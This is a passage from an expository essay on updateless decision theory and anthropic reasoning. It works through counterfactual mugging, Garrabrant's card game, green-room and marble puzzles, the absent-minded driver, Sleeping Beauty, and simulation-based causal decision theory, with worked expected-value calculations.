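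These thresholds take the prior as given, including the assumption that the agent is unlikely to meet a rival predictor who rewards people for refusing Omega. They also leave open whether someone who already knows how the coin landed should judge the choice by its average payoff over both sides of the coin.

### A card game with no mugger

Counterfactual mugging can seem like a trick because a stranger with uncanny powers demands money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game, devised by Garrabrant, that poses the same problem without the demand.

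Alice receives a random card, either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² dollars if it is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. They play only once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Bob does best by stating his true belief. If he thinks the chance of a high card is *q*, his expected loss is

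*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Alice simply wants him to think that the card is low.

She has four policies, and their costs follow from what Bob can infer.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
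| Always show the card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says 1/2, which costs her 25 cents. If she shows only low cards, he takes a hidden card to be high and says 1, which costs her a dollar. If she shows only high cards, he can again tell which card she has.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she updates on what she has drawn, she shows it and loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she would show a low card, she can't keep a high one secret. Under UDT she keeps the low card hidden and loses 25 cents that she could have saved.

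Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Drawing the low card corresponds to the coin landing tails, and the 25 cents Alice loses by hiding it corresponds to the $100. If she would hide a low card, she saves 75 cents when her card is high, because she loses only 25 cents instead of a dollar. Before the deal, hiding a low card therefore gains her 0.5 × 75¢ − 0.5 × 25¢, or 25 cents on average. The 75 cents comes from the inference Bob would have drawn about a hidden card, not from a promise.

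The same thing happens in ordinary life. A press office that denies every false rumour and answers "no comment" to the true ones soon reveals which rumours are true. To keep any secrets, it also has to answer "no comment" to rumours it could honestly deny.

Alice's best policy doesn't depend on the mix of cards. If a share *h* of the cards are high, never showing the card costs her *h*² dollars on average, while showing only low cards costs *h* dollars. Since *h* is less than 1, *h*² is the smaller loss.

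Bob's skill matters much more. If he had a fixed opinion about how people play this game, showing a low card wouldn't change how he would have read a hidden high one, so Alice would waste 25 cents by hiding it. Suppose again that high and low cards are equally common, and that Alice always hides a high card. Bob guesses whether she would also hide a low one, and trusts his guess completely. If he guesses right with probability *a*, hiding a low card costs Alice 1 − 0.75*a* dollars on average over both cards, and showing it costs 0.125 + 0.375*a*. Hiding it is better only if *a* is above 7/9, or about 78%, compared with 50.5% for Omega. The threshold is higher because the saving is only three times the sacrifice, instead of 100 times, and because Alice loses a dollar if Bob wrongly thinks she shows low cards and takes her hidden low card for a high one.

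## What changes when payoffs depend on the role an agent is given?

Omega and Bob both reward or punish an agent for what they think it would have done in a different situation. The same clash between prior and posterior can arise without any prediction. Suppose several people face one decision, chance picks which of them get to make it, and more of them get to make it in some states of the world than in others. Anyone chosen to decide then learns something about the world. In several puzzles from around 2009, this evidence favours a choice that the whole group would have ruled out beforehand.

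### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky posed the best-known of these puzzles in 2009. *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, quotes it at length. An experimenter looks up the 256th binary digit of pi. The agent doesn't know this digit, so it treats it as a fair coin toss. While the agent sleeps, the experimenter turns the agent into twenty copies. After "heads", 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. After "tails", 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red.

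The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they all say yes. The agent cares about all its copies equally, so it considers their total payoff.

If the green-room copies say yes, the total after heads is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3, or $12. After tails it is 2 × $1 − 18 × $3, or −$52. Before going to sleep, the agent values a policy of saying yes at

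0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

Saying no is worth nothing, so the agent wants its copies to say no. Then a copy wakes in a green room. Eighteen copies in twenty see green after heads, and only two in twenty after tails, so green is nine times as likely under heads. By Bayes' rule, the copy's probability of heads rises from 50% to 90%, and saying yes now seems to be worth

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

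The bet breaks even when the probability of heads is 81.25%. The prior lies below that figure and the posterior above it.

The digit of pi, like Nesov's deterministic coin, means that an agent can't refuse for the sake of copies in another quantum branch. Yudkowsky also anticipated that a causal decision theorist might doubt whether the other copies would give the same answer it does. He suggested fining everyone $50 if the answers conflicted, which gives each copy a reason to match the rest.

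His first suspicion was that the agent counts its green-room copies twice, once in the payoff and once in the probability of being one of them. So he tried a version in which no copy gains or loses anything. The agent now wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. (If they disagree, he destroys five.)

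| | Probability of heads | Value of saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Before going to sleep | 50% | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip |
| After waking in a green room | 90% | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips |

The stakes no longer grow with the number of copies in green rooms, and the agent doesn't care what happens to any of the copies, but the recommended choice still reverses.

A UDT agent says no in both versions. Yudkowsky reasoned that an agent that foresaw the reversal would want to change itself so that its copies did not update on the colour of their rooms. He took this as an argument against anthropic updating in general, which means using facts about one's own existence or position as evidence. But he was uneasy about abandoning such updating, because without it he saw no good way for an agent to reject the idea that it is a Boltzmann brain, a mind that particles have formed by chance,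 including its false memories.

### Ordinary people drawing marbles

The LessWrong commenter Psy-Kosh replied that the copies are irrelevant, and gave a version with twenty ordinary people who first agree on a strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and another holds 2 green and 18 red. The organiser uses the same digit of pi to pick a bucket. Each person draws a marble from it, keeps it, and looks at it in private. Everyone with a green marble then says whether to pay $1 to each person holding green and take $3 from each person holding red.

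The numbers are the same as before. Saying yes has an expected value to the group of −$20 when calculated before the draw and +$5.60 when calculated by anyone holding a green marble.

With copies, one could dispute whether waking in a green room is evidence, since some copy was bound to wake in one. It is much harder to dispute that a marble drawn from a bucket is evidence, since it is as ordinary as the first ball from Dai's urn. Yudkowsky conceded that the two problems looked equivalent, and that anyone who draws green should be 90% confident in the mostly green bucket. Psy-Kosh argued that if the reversal is a reason not to update on room colours, it is equally a reason not to update on marbles, a conclusion hardly anyone wants to accept.

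Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, tells the story with urns and has the twenty people split the total equally, so the example doesn't require anyone to care about the others. Each person gains 60 cents if the urn is mostly green and loses $2.60 if it is mostly red. Before anyone has a ball, the bet therefore costs each person $1 on average, but it seems worth 28 cents to someone with a green ball.

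Neal insists that 90% is the correct belief for that person, and counting the draws supports him. Over 100 rounds, with each urn used in 50, people draw 900 green balls from the mostly green urn and 100 from the other. So if everyone holding a green ball guesses that their urn is mostly green, 90% of them are right. Yet if they accept the bet every time, the group wins a total of $600 in the rounds with the mostly green urn and loses $2,600 in the others, an average loss of $20 a round.

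Ape in the coat adds a second, private bet that makes the oddity clearer. Each person also guesses how the coin landed, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. Someone who sees green should guess heads, which gives her an expected $8. A UDT agent does the same, because the policy of guessing by one's own colour also has an expected value of $8 before anyone sees a colour. So each person should use her colour to make the private bet, even though the group loses money if its members use it in the shared one.

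### One decider or nine

A later restatement of Psy-Kosh's problem on LessWrong simplifies it further. Ten people who care about a charity sit in separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, becomes a decider. If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns her own role but nobody else's. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay".

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
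|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 to the charity | $1,000 to the charity |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten people agree beforehand that deciders will say "yea", the charity can expect 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000, or $550. They agree on "nay" instead, because that gives the charity $700 for certain.

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. That had a 10% chance of happening after heads and a 90% chance after tails, so she becomes 90% confident of tails. If she expects every other decider to answer as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $910. "Nay" is still worth $700.

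The people who learn that they are bystanders also update, in the opposite direction.

| What the person knows | Probability of tails | "Yea" | "Nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | $550 | $700 |
| She is a decider | 90% | $910 | $700 |
| She is a bystander | 10% | $190 | $700 |

Each person has an even chance of becoming a decider, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550, so the three values for "yea" are consistent. A bystander hopes even more strongly than before that the deciders will say "nay". But only the deciders choose, and in every round they all have evidence that favours "yea". If they act on it, the charity averages $550 a round instead of the $700 it could have had.

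The restatement contains no predictor, copying or amnesia. Answering "nay" just because UDT requires it earns no credit. A solver also has to find the mistake in the $910 calculation, and Neal, for one, looks for it in what a decider assumes about the other deciders.

Philosophers had independently found a similar reversal. In *The puzzle of the hats*, submitted in early 2008, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) describe three people who each put on a hat in the dark. Fair coin tosses determine whether each hat is black or white. When the lights come on, each person sees the other two hats but not her own. All three want the group to make as much money as possible.

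In one version, a bookie offers to buy a single bet from the group for $8/3, or about $2.67. The seller must pay out $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. The group therefore loses $4/3 if the colours differ and gains $8/3 if they match. Before the lights come on, the chance that the colours differ is 3/4, and selling is worth

3/4 × (−$4/3) + 1/4 × $8/3 = −$1/3

Someone who then sees two matching hats knows that everything depends on her own. The chance that the colours differ falls to 1/2, and selling is worth

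1/2 × (−$4/3) + 1/2 × $8/3 = +$2/3

At least one of the three always sees a matching pair of hats. If the colours differ, exactly one person does, and if all the hats match, everyone does. So if each of them volunteers to sell whenever she sees a match, the bookie always gets his bet and the group loses 33 cents on average. Here too, the favourable state has more deciders.

### A million people and a biased coin

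Fallenstein, the co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, used a much larger version to argue that Psy-Kosh's problem is a kind of counterfactual mugging. The argument appears in *SUDT*, short for "simple updateless decision theory". Under this theory, the best policy π is the one that maximises

EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) × u(o(w, π))

Here o(w, π) is the outcome of following the whole policy π in world w. Whoever sets up the problem specifies these outcomes by hand, which replaces Dai's "mathematical intuition". The formula doesn't include which situations anyone experiences in which world, so it has no term for an update. If several people share the same utility function, asking each person counts as a separate situation, and a policy assigns an answer to each situation.

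Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging has higher stakes than Nesov's. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose H or T. If the agent chooses H, Omega creates a benevolent AI, and if it chooses T, Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted this choice, then destroyed the world if it predicted H and created the AI if it predicted T. A policy of choosing H therefore leads to the good outcome with probability 1/1,000, while choosing T does so with probability 999/1,000. *SUDT* recommends T for this reason, even though the agent knows for certain that choosing T will now destroy the world.

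In the version with many people, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T. If it lands tails, Omega picks one at random and asks only that person. Everyone wants the world to survive, which happens if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the person Omega asks chooses T.

Beforehand, the policy on which everyone would choose T again succeeds with probability 999/1,000, against 1/1,000 for H. Omega was certain to ask any given person after heads, but had only one chance in a million of asking her after tails, so being asked raises her odds of heads to about 1,000 to 1. If she assumes that everyone else reasons as she does, H seems to save the world with a probability of about 99.9%. But if all million people reason this way, they will destroy the world 99.9% of the time,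 because the coin lands tails that often and the one person Omega then asks chooses H.

The size of the group produces the conflict. With N people, a person Omega asks should put the odds of heads to tails at N to 999. If she is the only participant, being asked gives her no information, and T is the better choice before and after. The odds are even at 999 people, and above that the posterior favours H. As N grows, the probability of tails shrinks towards zero, its value in counterfactual mugging.

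This is the basis of Fallenstein's comparison. In the mugging, the agent chooses for the sake of a world that its evidence has ruled out. In the version with a million people, tails covers a million equally likely cases, one for each person Omega might pick. Being asked rules out 999,999 of them and leaves the one in which Omega picked her. The evidence makes tails very improbable without making it impossible, so Fallenstein calls the problem the "probably counterfactual mugging". (She also argues that a decider whom Omega never asks still counts, because the one it does ask reasons in the same way.)

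The same calculation works for the ten people and the charity. There are twenty equally likely cases, ten with a different sole decider after heads and ten with a different bystander after tails. "Nay" gets the charity $600 more than "yea" in each heads case and $300 less in each tails case. Over all twenty cases, "nay" gets it $3,000 more, an average of $150 per case. A person who learns that she is a decider can rule out nine of the ten heads cases, because someone else is the sole decider in them, and the one tails case in which she is the bystander. In the one heads case and nine tails cases that remain, "nay" gets the charity $2,100 less in total, an average of $210 less per case.

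*SUDT* treats a million-copy version of Yudkowsky's green rooms in the same way. All the copies wake in green rooms after heads, and only one does after tails. Since the copies in green rooms can't tell themselves apart, there is only one situation to plan for, and the formal problem is the same as the mugging. Fallenstein thinks the problem with a million people matters because nobody can object to the updating in it. Someone whom Omega asks should believe that the coin landed heads. If an expected-utility calculation using that belief still gives the wrong choice, it is not very surprising that the same thing happens with copies.

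| Problem | Who decides | What a decider learns | Who gains from the best prior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | One agent, after tails | Tails, for certain | The same agent, had the coin landed heads |
| Green rooms | 18 copies or 2 | Heads is 90% likely | All the copies together, or nobody in the paperclip version |
| Psy-Kosh's ten people | One person or nine | Tails is 90% likely | A charity that all ten support |
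| Fallenstein's million people | Everyone or one person | Heads is about 99.9% likely | Everyone |

The two cases differ because someone who pays Omega after tails knows that the $100 will do no good in the world she is in, whereas a decider who says "nay" may do some good in hers. She has a 10% chance of being the only decider, and if she is, her answer earns the charity an extra $600.

The people in Psy-Kosh's problem also want the same thing, and a LessWrong commenter showed what happens when people don't. A coin toss chooses one of two strangers who care nothing for each other. The chosen stranger is asked for $100, and if she pays, the other gets $10,000. If both are willing to pay, each can expect $4,950, as in Nesov's problem. But a stranger who would refuse while the other would pay can expect $5,000, so this version is also a prisoner's dilemma.

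## Can an agent that updates reach the same choices?

In the problem of the ten people and the charity, a decider is right to be 90% confident of tails. But the charity loses money if every decider therefore values "yea" at $910. An updateless agent avoids this loss, but someone who wants to update on the evidence needs another way to reach "nay" while remaining 90% confident of tails.

### What the $910 measures

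Suppose every decider says "yea" in 1,000 rounds. The charity gets $100 in each of the about 500 heads rounds and $1,000 in each of the tails rounds, an average of $550 a round. If every decider then writes down what the charity received in her round, there are 500 notes from the heads rounds and 4,500 from the tails rounds, and their average is $910. Both averages are correct, but the second counts each $1,000 donation nine times because nine people write it down.

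So if every decider says "yea", $910 is an accurate forecast of what the charity will receive, on average, in the rounds where a given person decides. But she is a bystander in half of all rounds, and in those the charity averages only $190. If her reasoning leads deciders to say "yea", they also say it in the rounds she sits out. The $910 average excludes those rounds, so it is a poor guide to what all ten people should do.

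Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world, n(w) the number of deciders in it, and V(w) what the group gets there if all the deciders give a certain answer. Before the coin toss, the group compares answers by

Σ P(w) × V(w)

Someone who learns that she is a decider gives more weight to worlds with many deciders, which multiplies each P(w) by n(w). If she also assumes that the others will answer as she does, she credits her own answer with the whole of V(w). She therefore compares answers by

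Σ P(w) × n(w) × V(w) / (average number of deciders)

For "yea" this is (0.5 × 1 × $100 + 0.5 × 9 × $1,000) / 5, or $910. The extra n(w) doesn't change the ranking of the answers if every world has the same number of deciders. Otherwise, it can reverse the ranking.

### Sharing responsibility, and asking whose answer counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people who make a decision together should each take responsibility for only a share of the result. After tails, each of the nine deciders then counts a ninth of the donation:

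"Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

"Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

These are a fifth of the prior values, $550 and $700, because there are five deciders on average. Dividing by n(w) cancels the multiplication by n(w), so the ranking always matches the one from the prior. The division also works for Yudkowsky's paperclips, where saying yes is worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips.

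The arithmetic is right, but the reason for dividing is less clear. Any one of the nine deciders can cost the charity the entire donation by disagreeing with the rest, so it is odd to call her responsible for only a ninth of it. She also has to know which results to divide. In the private bet from the marble problem, someone who sees green can expect to win $8 by guessing heads. If she divided each possible result by the number of people holding green, the guess would seem to be worth 0.9 × $10/18 − 0.1 × $10/2, or $0.

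Another repair changes the rules slightly, so that the organiser picks one decider at random and does whatever she says. If all the deciders would give the same answer, the charity receives the same amount as before. But each decider can now work out the odds of heads and tails supposing that her answer counts. Her answer is certain to count after heads and has a 1 in 9 chance of counting after tails. Being a decider made the odds nine to one in favour of tails, and supposing that her answer counts brings them back to even. "Yea" is then worth $550 and "nay" $700.

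She should decide on that basis, because her answer makes no difference if the organiser has picked someone else. A voter does the same when she considers only the case where her vote would break a tie. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and it leaves her 90% confident of tails. But under the original rules, every decider's answer counts in every round, so she can't use the supposition to return to even odds.

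### Taking the other answers as given

A causal decision theorist would object to the $910 for a different reason. A decider's answer has no effect on what people say in the other rooms, so she should treat their answers as fixed and ask what hers will add.

| What she expects any other deciders to say | Value of "yea" | Value of "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |

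Each answer is best if she expects the others to give it. A policy is stable, or "ratifiable" in decision theorists' terms, if it is still the best choice for an agent that expects to follow it, so both "everyone says yea" and "everyone says nay" are stable. If she isn't sure what the others will say, "yea" is better when she puts the chance of their saying "yea" above about 45%.

CDT therefore permits the best policy but doesn't require it. That may be enough if the ten people can talk beforehand. They will agree on "nay", and a decider who trusts the others to keep the agreement has good reason to keep it herself, even though she is now 90% confident of tails. She doesn't have to ignore her evidence or bind herself in advance.

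Even a little doubt about the others, which is where Neal looks for the mistake, makes a large difference. Take the marble version, where a unanimous yes gains the group $12 or loses it $52, and suppose that each person holding green says yes with probability *p*. For someone who updates to 90% and asks what her own yes would bring about, saying yes is worth

0.9 × *p*¹⁷ × $12 − 0.1 × *p* × $52

because her yes only has an effect if all the other holders of green say yes too. This is $5.60 if *p* is 1. But it is negative if *p* is below about 95.5%, because 17 other people are much less likely to be unanimous than one.

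Before anyone draws a marble, the group's expected gain is

0.5 × *p*¹⁸ × $12 − 0.5 × *p*² × $52

The rate at which this expression changes as *p* rises is exactly ten times the individual's sum, because ten people hold green on average. So someone who updates and then reasons causally is calculating whether the group would gain if everybody became slightly more willing to say yes. No such change helps at the group's best policy, so nobody has a reason to depart from it. But the same is true of any policy that does better than slightly different ones, including "everyone says yes", even though it loses $20 on average.

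### The absent-minded driver

A single person with a bad memory can face the same difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The driver comes to an intersection, and to a second if he doesn't exit at the first, but he can't tell which one he is at. In the version in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025), he gets 0 for exiting at the first intersection, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

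If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to continue, which gets him 1, because a plan to exit would take him off at the first intersection for 0. But when he arrives at an intersection, he reasons that he is as likely to be at the second as at the first, so exiting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. If he infers from this that he is someone who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where continuing is better, and then the same argument for exiting applies again.

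Now let him continue with probability *p* at each intersection. The plan is worth

4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. On 900 trips with this plan, he comes to the first intersection 900 times and to the second 600 times. When he finds himself at an intersection, he can therefore put the chance that it is the first at 3/5. If he asks only what his present act will lead to, and expects to follow the plan at any later intersection, he gets

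Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

(The 2 is his expected payoff at the second intersection, 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1.) The acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Both figures are above 4/3 because they count a trip twice if he reaches both intersections, just as the $910 counts a donation nine times.

Weighting situations by how often the agent is in them is called thirding. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a general formula, which divides the probability of reaching a decision point by the average number of times the agent faces a point that looks the same.

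The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Armstrong (2017) describes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since on average a third of her wakings follow heads. Halvers hold that she should stay at 1/2, since she was sure to wake either way. The literature also calls these views the self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption, respectively. Armstrong points out that counting cases doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether one counts wakings or experiments.

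The driver's causal calculation depends on which view he takes. A halver divides the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it. Under the best plan, this puts the chance that he is at the first intersection at 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3. Exiting is then worth 1.33 and continuing 1.67, so he departs from the plan. A thirder can also go wrong if he assumes that his present decision will govern any intersection still to come. The only plan he can then stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

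Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied to Piccione and Rubinstein that the considerations at the planning stage and at the intersection differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to how the problem is set up, arguing that a proper model never treats two decisions on the same route as one. Piccione and Rubinstein proved the general result behind the 1.6. If an agent's decisions are linked only by its following the same policy at all of them, the policy that is best by the prior is always stable under CDT with thirding. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended a related approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium.

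### When the agent might be a simulation

Predictors seem to be a harder case for CDT. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent in detail, the agent may not be able to tell whether it is the original or the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed this possibility in 2005, and Neal did so in 2006. Cooper and colleagues work it out for Newcomb's problem. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. In reality, it costs the agent $1,000. If each is equally likely, taking one box is better by

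0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A causal decision theorist who reasons this way takes one box.

The method also covers the predictor that is right 75% of the time. Suppose it tosses a coin. After heads it fills the box at random, and after tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halving, and either is high enough for it to take one box. The two views can lead to different choices when the predictor is very weak and rarely runs a simulation. A thirder takes one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for the best policy. A halver's threshold is about 50.1%.

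In counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega simulates its request for $100 only if the coin has landed heads. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying costs $100 in the first case and secures $10,000 in the second, so its expected value is $4,950 and a causal decision theorist pays. A policy of paying has the same expected value before the coin is tossed.

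The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about money that only the real agent will receive, and that the agent doubts Omega's statement that the coin landed tails. In Nesov's version, the agent is certain that the coin landed tails, so it is also certain that it isn't in a simulation Omega runs after heads, and it refuses to pay. A CDT agent pays only if Omega's request leaves it unsure how the coin really landed, and a problem with that uncertainty is different from Nesov's.

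Even with the doubt in place, it is easy to count simulations wrongly. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and offers a prize of only $100 after heads. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. After heads, Omega runs two simulations and picks one at random to settle whether it awards the prize. There are now two simulated agents for every real one, so a thirder gives a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. It is tempting to calculate

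2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = +$33

and pay. But each simulation has only a 1/2 chance of being the one that settles the prize, so the correct sum is

2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33

and the agent refuses. The naive sum credits both simulations with the same $100.

If Omega instead awards the prize only when both simulations pay, the naive sum is correct for an agent that expects its counterparts to pay, because its own refusal would lose the whole prize. Paying and refusing are then both stable, as with "yea" and "nay", even though paying loses money on average.

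*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies a similar stability test to a version of Newcomb's problem with a side bet. The participant believes that a highly reliable predictor's simulation of her is a second conscious being whose experience feels just like hers. She tentatively chooses a strategy, revises her probabilities in light of that choice, and keeps the strategy only if it still has the highest causal expected utility. If she randomises, every option she might take must have the same causal expected utility, as exiting and continuing do for the driver.

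### How far the method extends

Many predictors don't simulate anyone. A friend may predict someone from having known them for a long time, and a twin may think the same way they do. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent can treat every such connection as if it came from simulations. They represent the connection by a function F. If the agent performs an act with probability *p*, the friend or twin performs it with probability F(*p*).

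In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora wakes twice with no memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

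Suppose Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea on each waking. With probability 5/6 Theodora does what the majority of them did, and otherwise she does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea, reasoning as a thirder, assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one. Three policies are stable in this case.

| How often Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff |
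|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 |
| About 36% of the time | 1.68 |
| About 88% of the time | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is her best policy and cooperating 36% of the time is her worst, so stability alone is only a weak reason to choose a policy.

Whether the best policy is stable depends on F. An exact simulation model exists if and only if F can be written as a polynomial without negative coefficients, and then the best policy is always stable. If F is merely continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the agent can use increasingly accurate simulation models. Cooper and colleagues prove that these models have stable policies that converge on the set of best policies. If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, they replace explicit simulations with an extension of thirding, in which the agent weights each thing it might be, roughly, by how strongly that thing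 responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The best policy is again stable because, as in the marble problem, no small change improves it.

The method fails if F jumps. Suppose a predictor poisoned a bottle of wine if it foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy expects the wine to be safe, so it would rather drink if there is any chance that it is the real agent. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can make abstaining stable in this case. Roughly, they count a theory as reasonable if it has an agent with an exact copy take seriously that it might be the copy, and give no probability to situations its policy never leads to.

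It can also fail if the agent and its simulation can't randomise independently. Suppose the agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not choose. If the simulation declined both, the predictor put the $3 in a random box. With independent coin tosses, the agent can choose a box at random and gain 50 cents on average. Without them, any box the agent chooses is the one its simulation chose, which is empty, so the best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline will think each box has an even chance of holding $3, so paying $1 to open one will seem worthwhile.

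Even when the method works, the agent may have to give some probability to being someone who sees different things. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins with different-coloured shoes, an agent that looks at its feet knows which twin it is. If it takes that knowledge at face value and follows CDT, it defects. To make cooperation stable, the agent must allow that it might be its twin, or something inside its twin's reasoning, despite the shoes it sees. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves, which is a much bigger step than updating on a marble.

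### Judging beliefs by the bets they lead to

This work chooses self-locating beliefs partly because they fit the best policy. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes the general approach, which is to turn a puzzle like Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem, work out how an agent with each of the rival beliefs would act, and ask whether those acts seem reasonable on reflection. A special case uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose money.

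In 2010, the philosopher Briggs published a Dutch book against one kind of Beauty, shown here with round numbers. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails, for an average gain of $1.50. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 if the coin landed heads and wins $6 if it landed tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $6 + $6).

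On waking, a causal decision theorist counts only the current bet. An evidential decision theorist assumes that she makes the same choice on both days, so she counts $12 after tails.

| Value of the waking bet | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$2.33 | −$6.50 |
| EDT | +$1.67 | −$3.50 |

Only the evidential thirder accepts the waking bet. She counts the two wakings once in her probabilities and again in her winnings, which is the mistake behind the $910. Under the prior, a policy of accepting the bet has an expected value of −$3.50, the same as the evidential halver's figure. The causal thirder's figure is two thirds of that because it is the value per waking, and there are 1.5 wakings on average.

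Armstrong points out that an evidential halver usually makes the same choices as a causal thirder, so one can't work out either Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from what she does. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such problems. His anthropic decision theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT, uses only the ordinary chance of each outcome, the agent's utilities, and the fact that identical agents choose alike.

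Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total across her wakings, buying at a price of *x* is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − *x*), so she should pay up to about 67 cents. If she wants the largest average per waking, it is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × (1 − *x*), so she should pay no more than 50 cents. She bets like a thirder in the first case and like a halver in the second because she values different things, though both calculations give tails a probability of 1/2.

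For agents that are not identical, Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are linked, and they are true if the agents hold them. If all ten people in the charity problem believe that every decider will give the same answer, and act on that belief, they will give the same answer. Each can then compare $550 with $700 and say "nay". This comparison doesn't use the 90% probability, although a decider would still be right to use it for a private bet on the coin.

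### Does a losing bet refute a belief?

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that losing money on bets like Briggs's is no reason for an evidential thirder to give up thirding or EDT. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, so she sees that the full set of bets loses money and commits to taking only the first. If she hasn't committed herself, then when she wakes she believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and the second bet is good given that belief. DiGiovanni compares this to counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit to paying if it gets the chance, but has no such reason to pay if it first hears of the deal after tails.

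This defends the belief but gives up the policy. An evidential thirder who can't commit early still takes the losing combination, and a decider who reasons the same way still says "yea". DiGiovanni accepts this because he sees no reason why someone who has already woken up, or already learned that she is a decider, should choose as if she still occupied the earlier standpoint. He later cited Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality" as a precedent. On that view, what is rational for a person now does not depend on what she thought or planned at other times.

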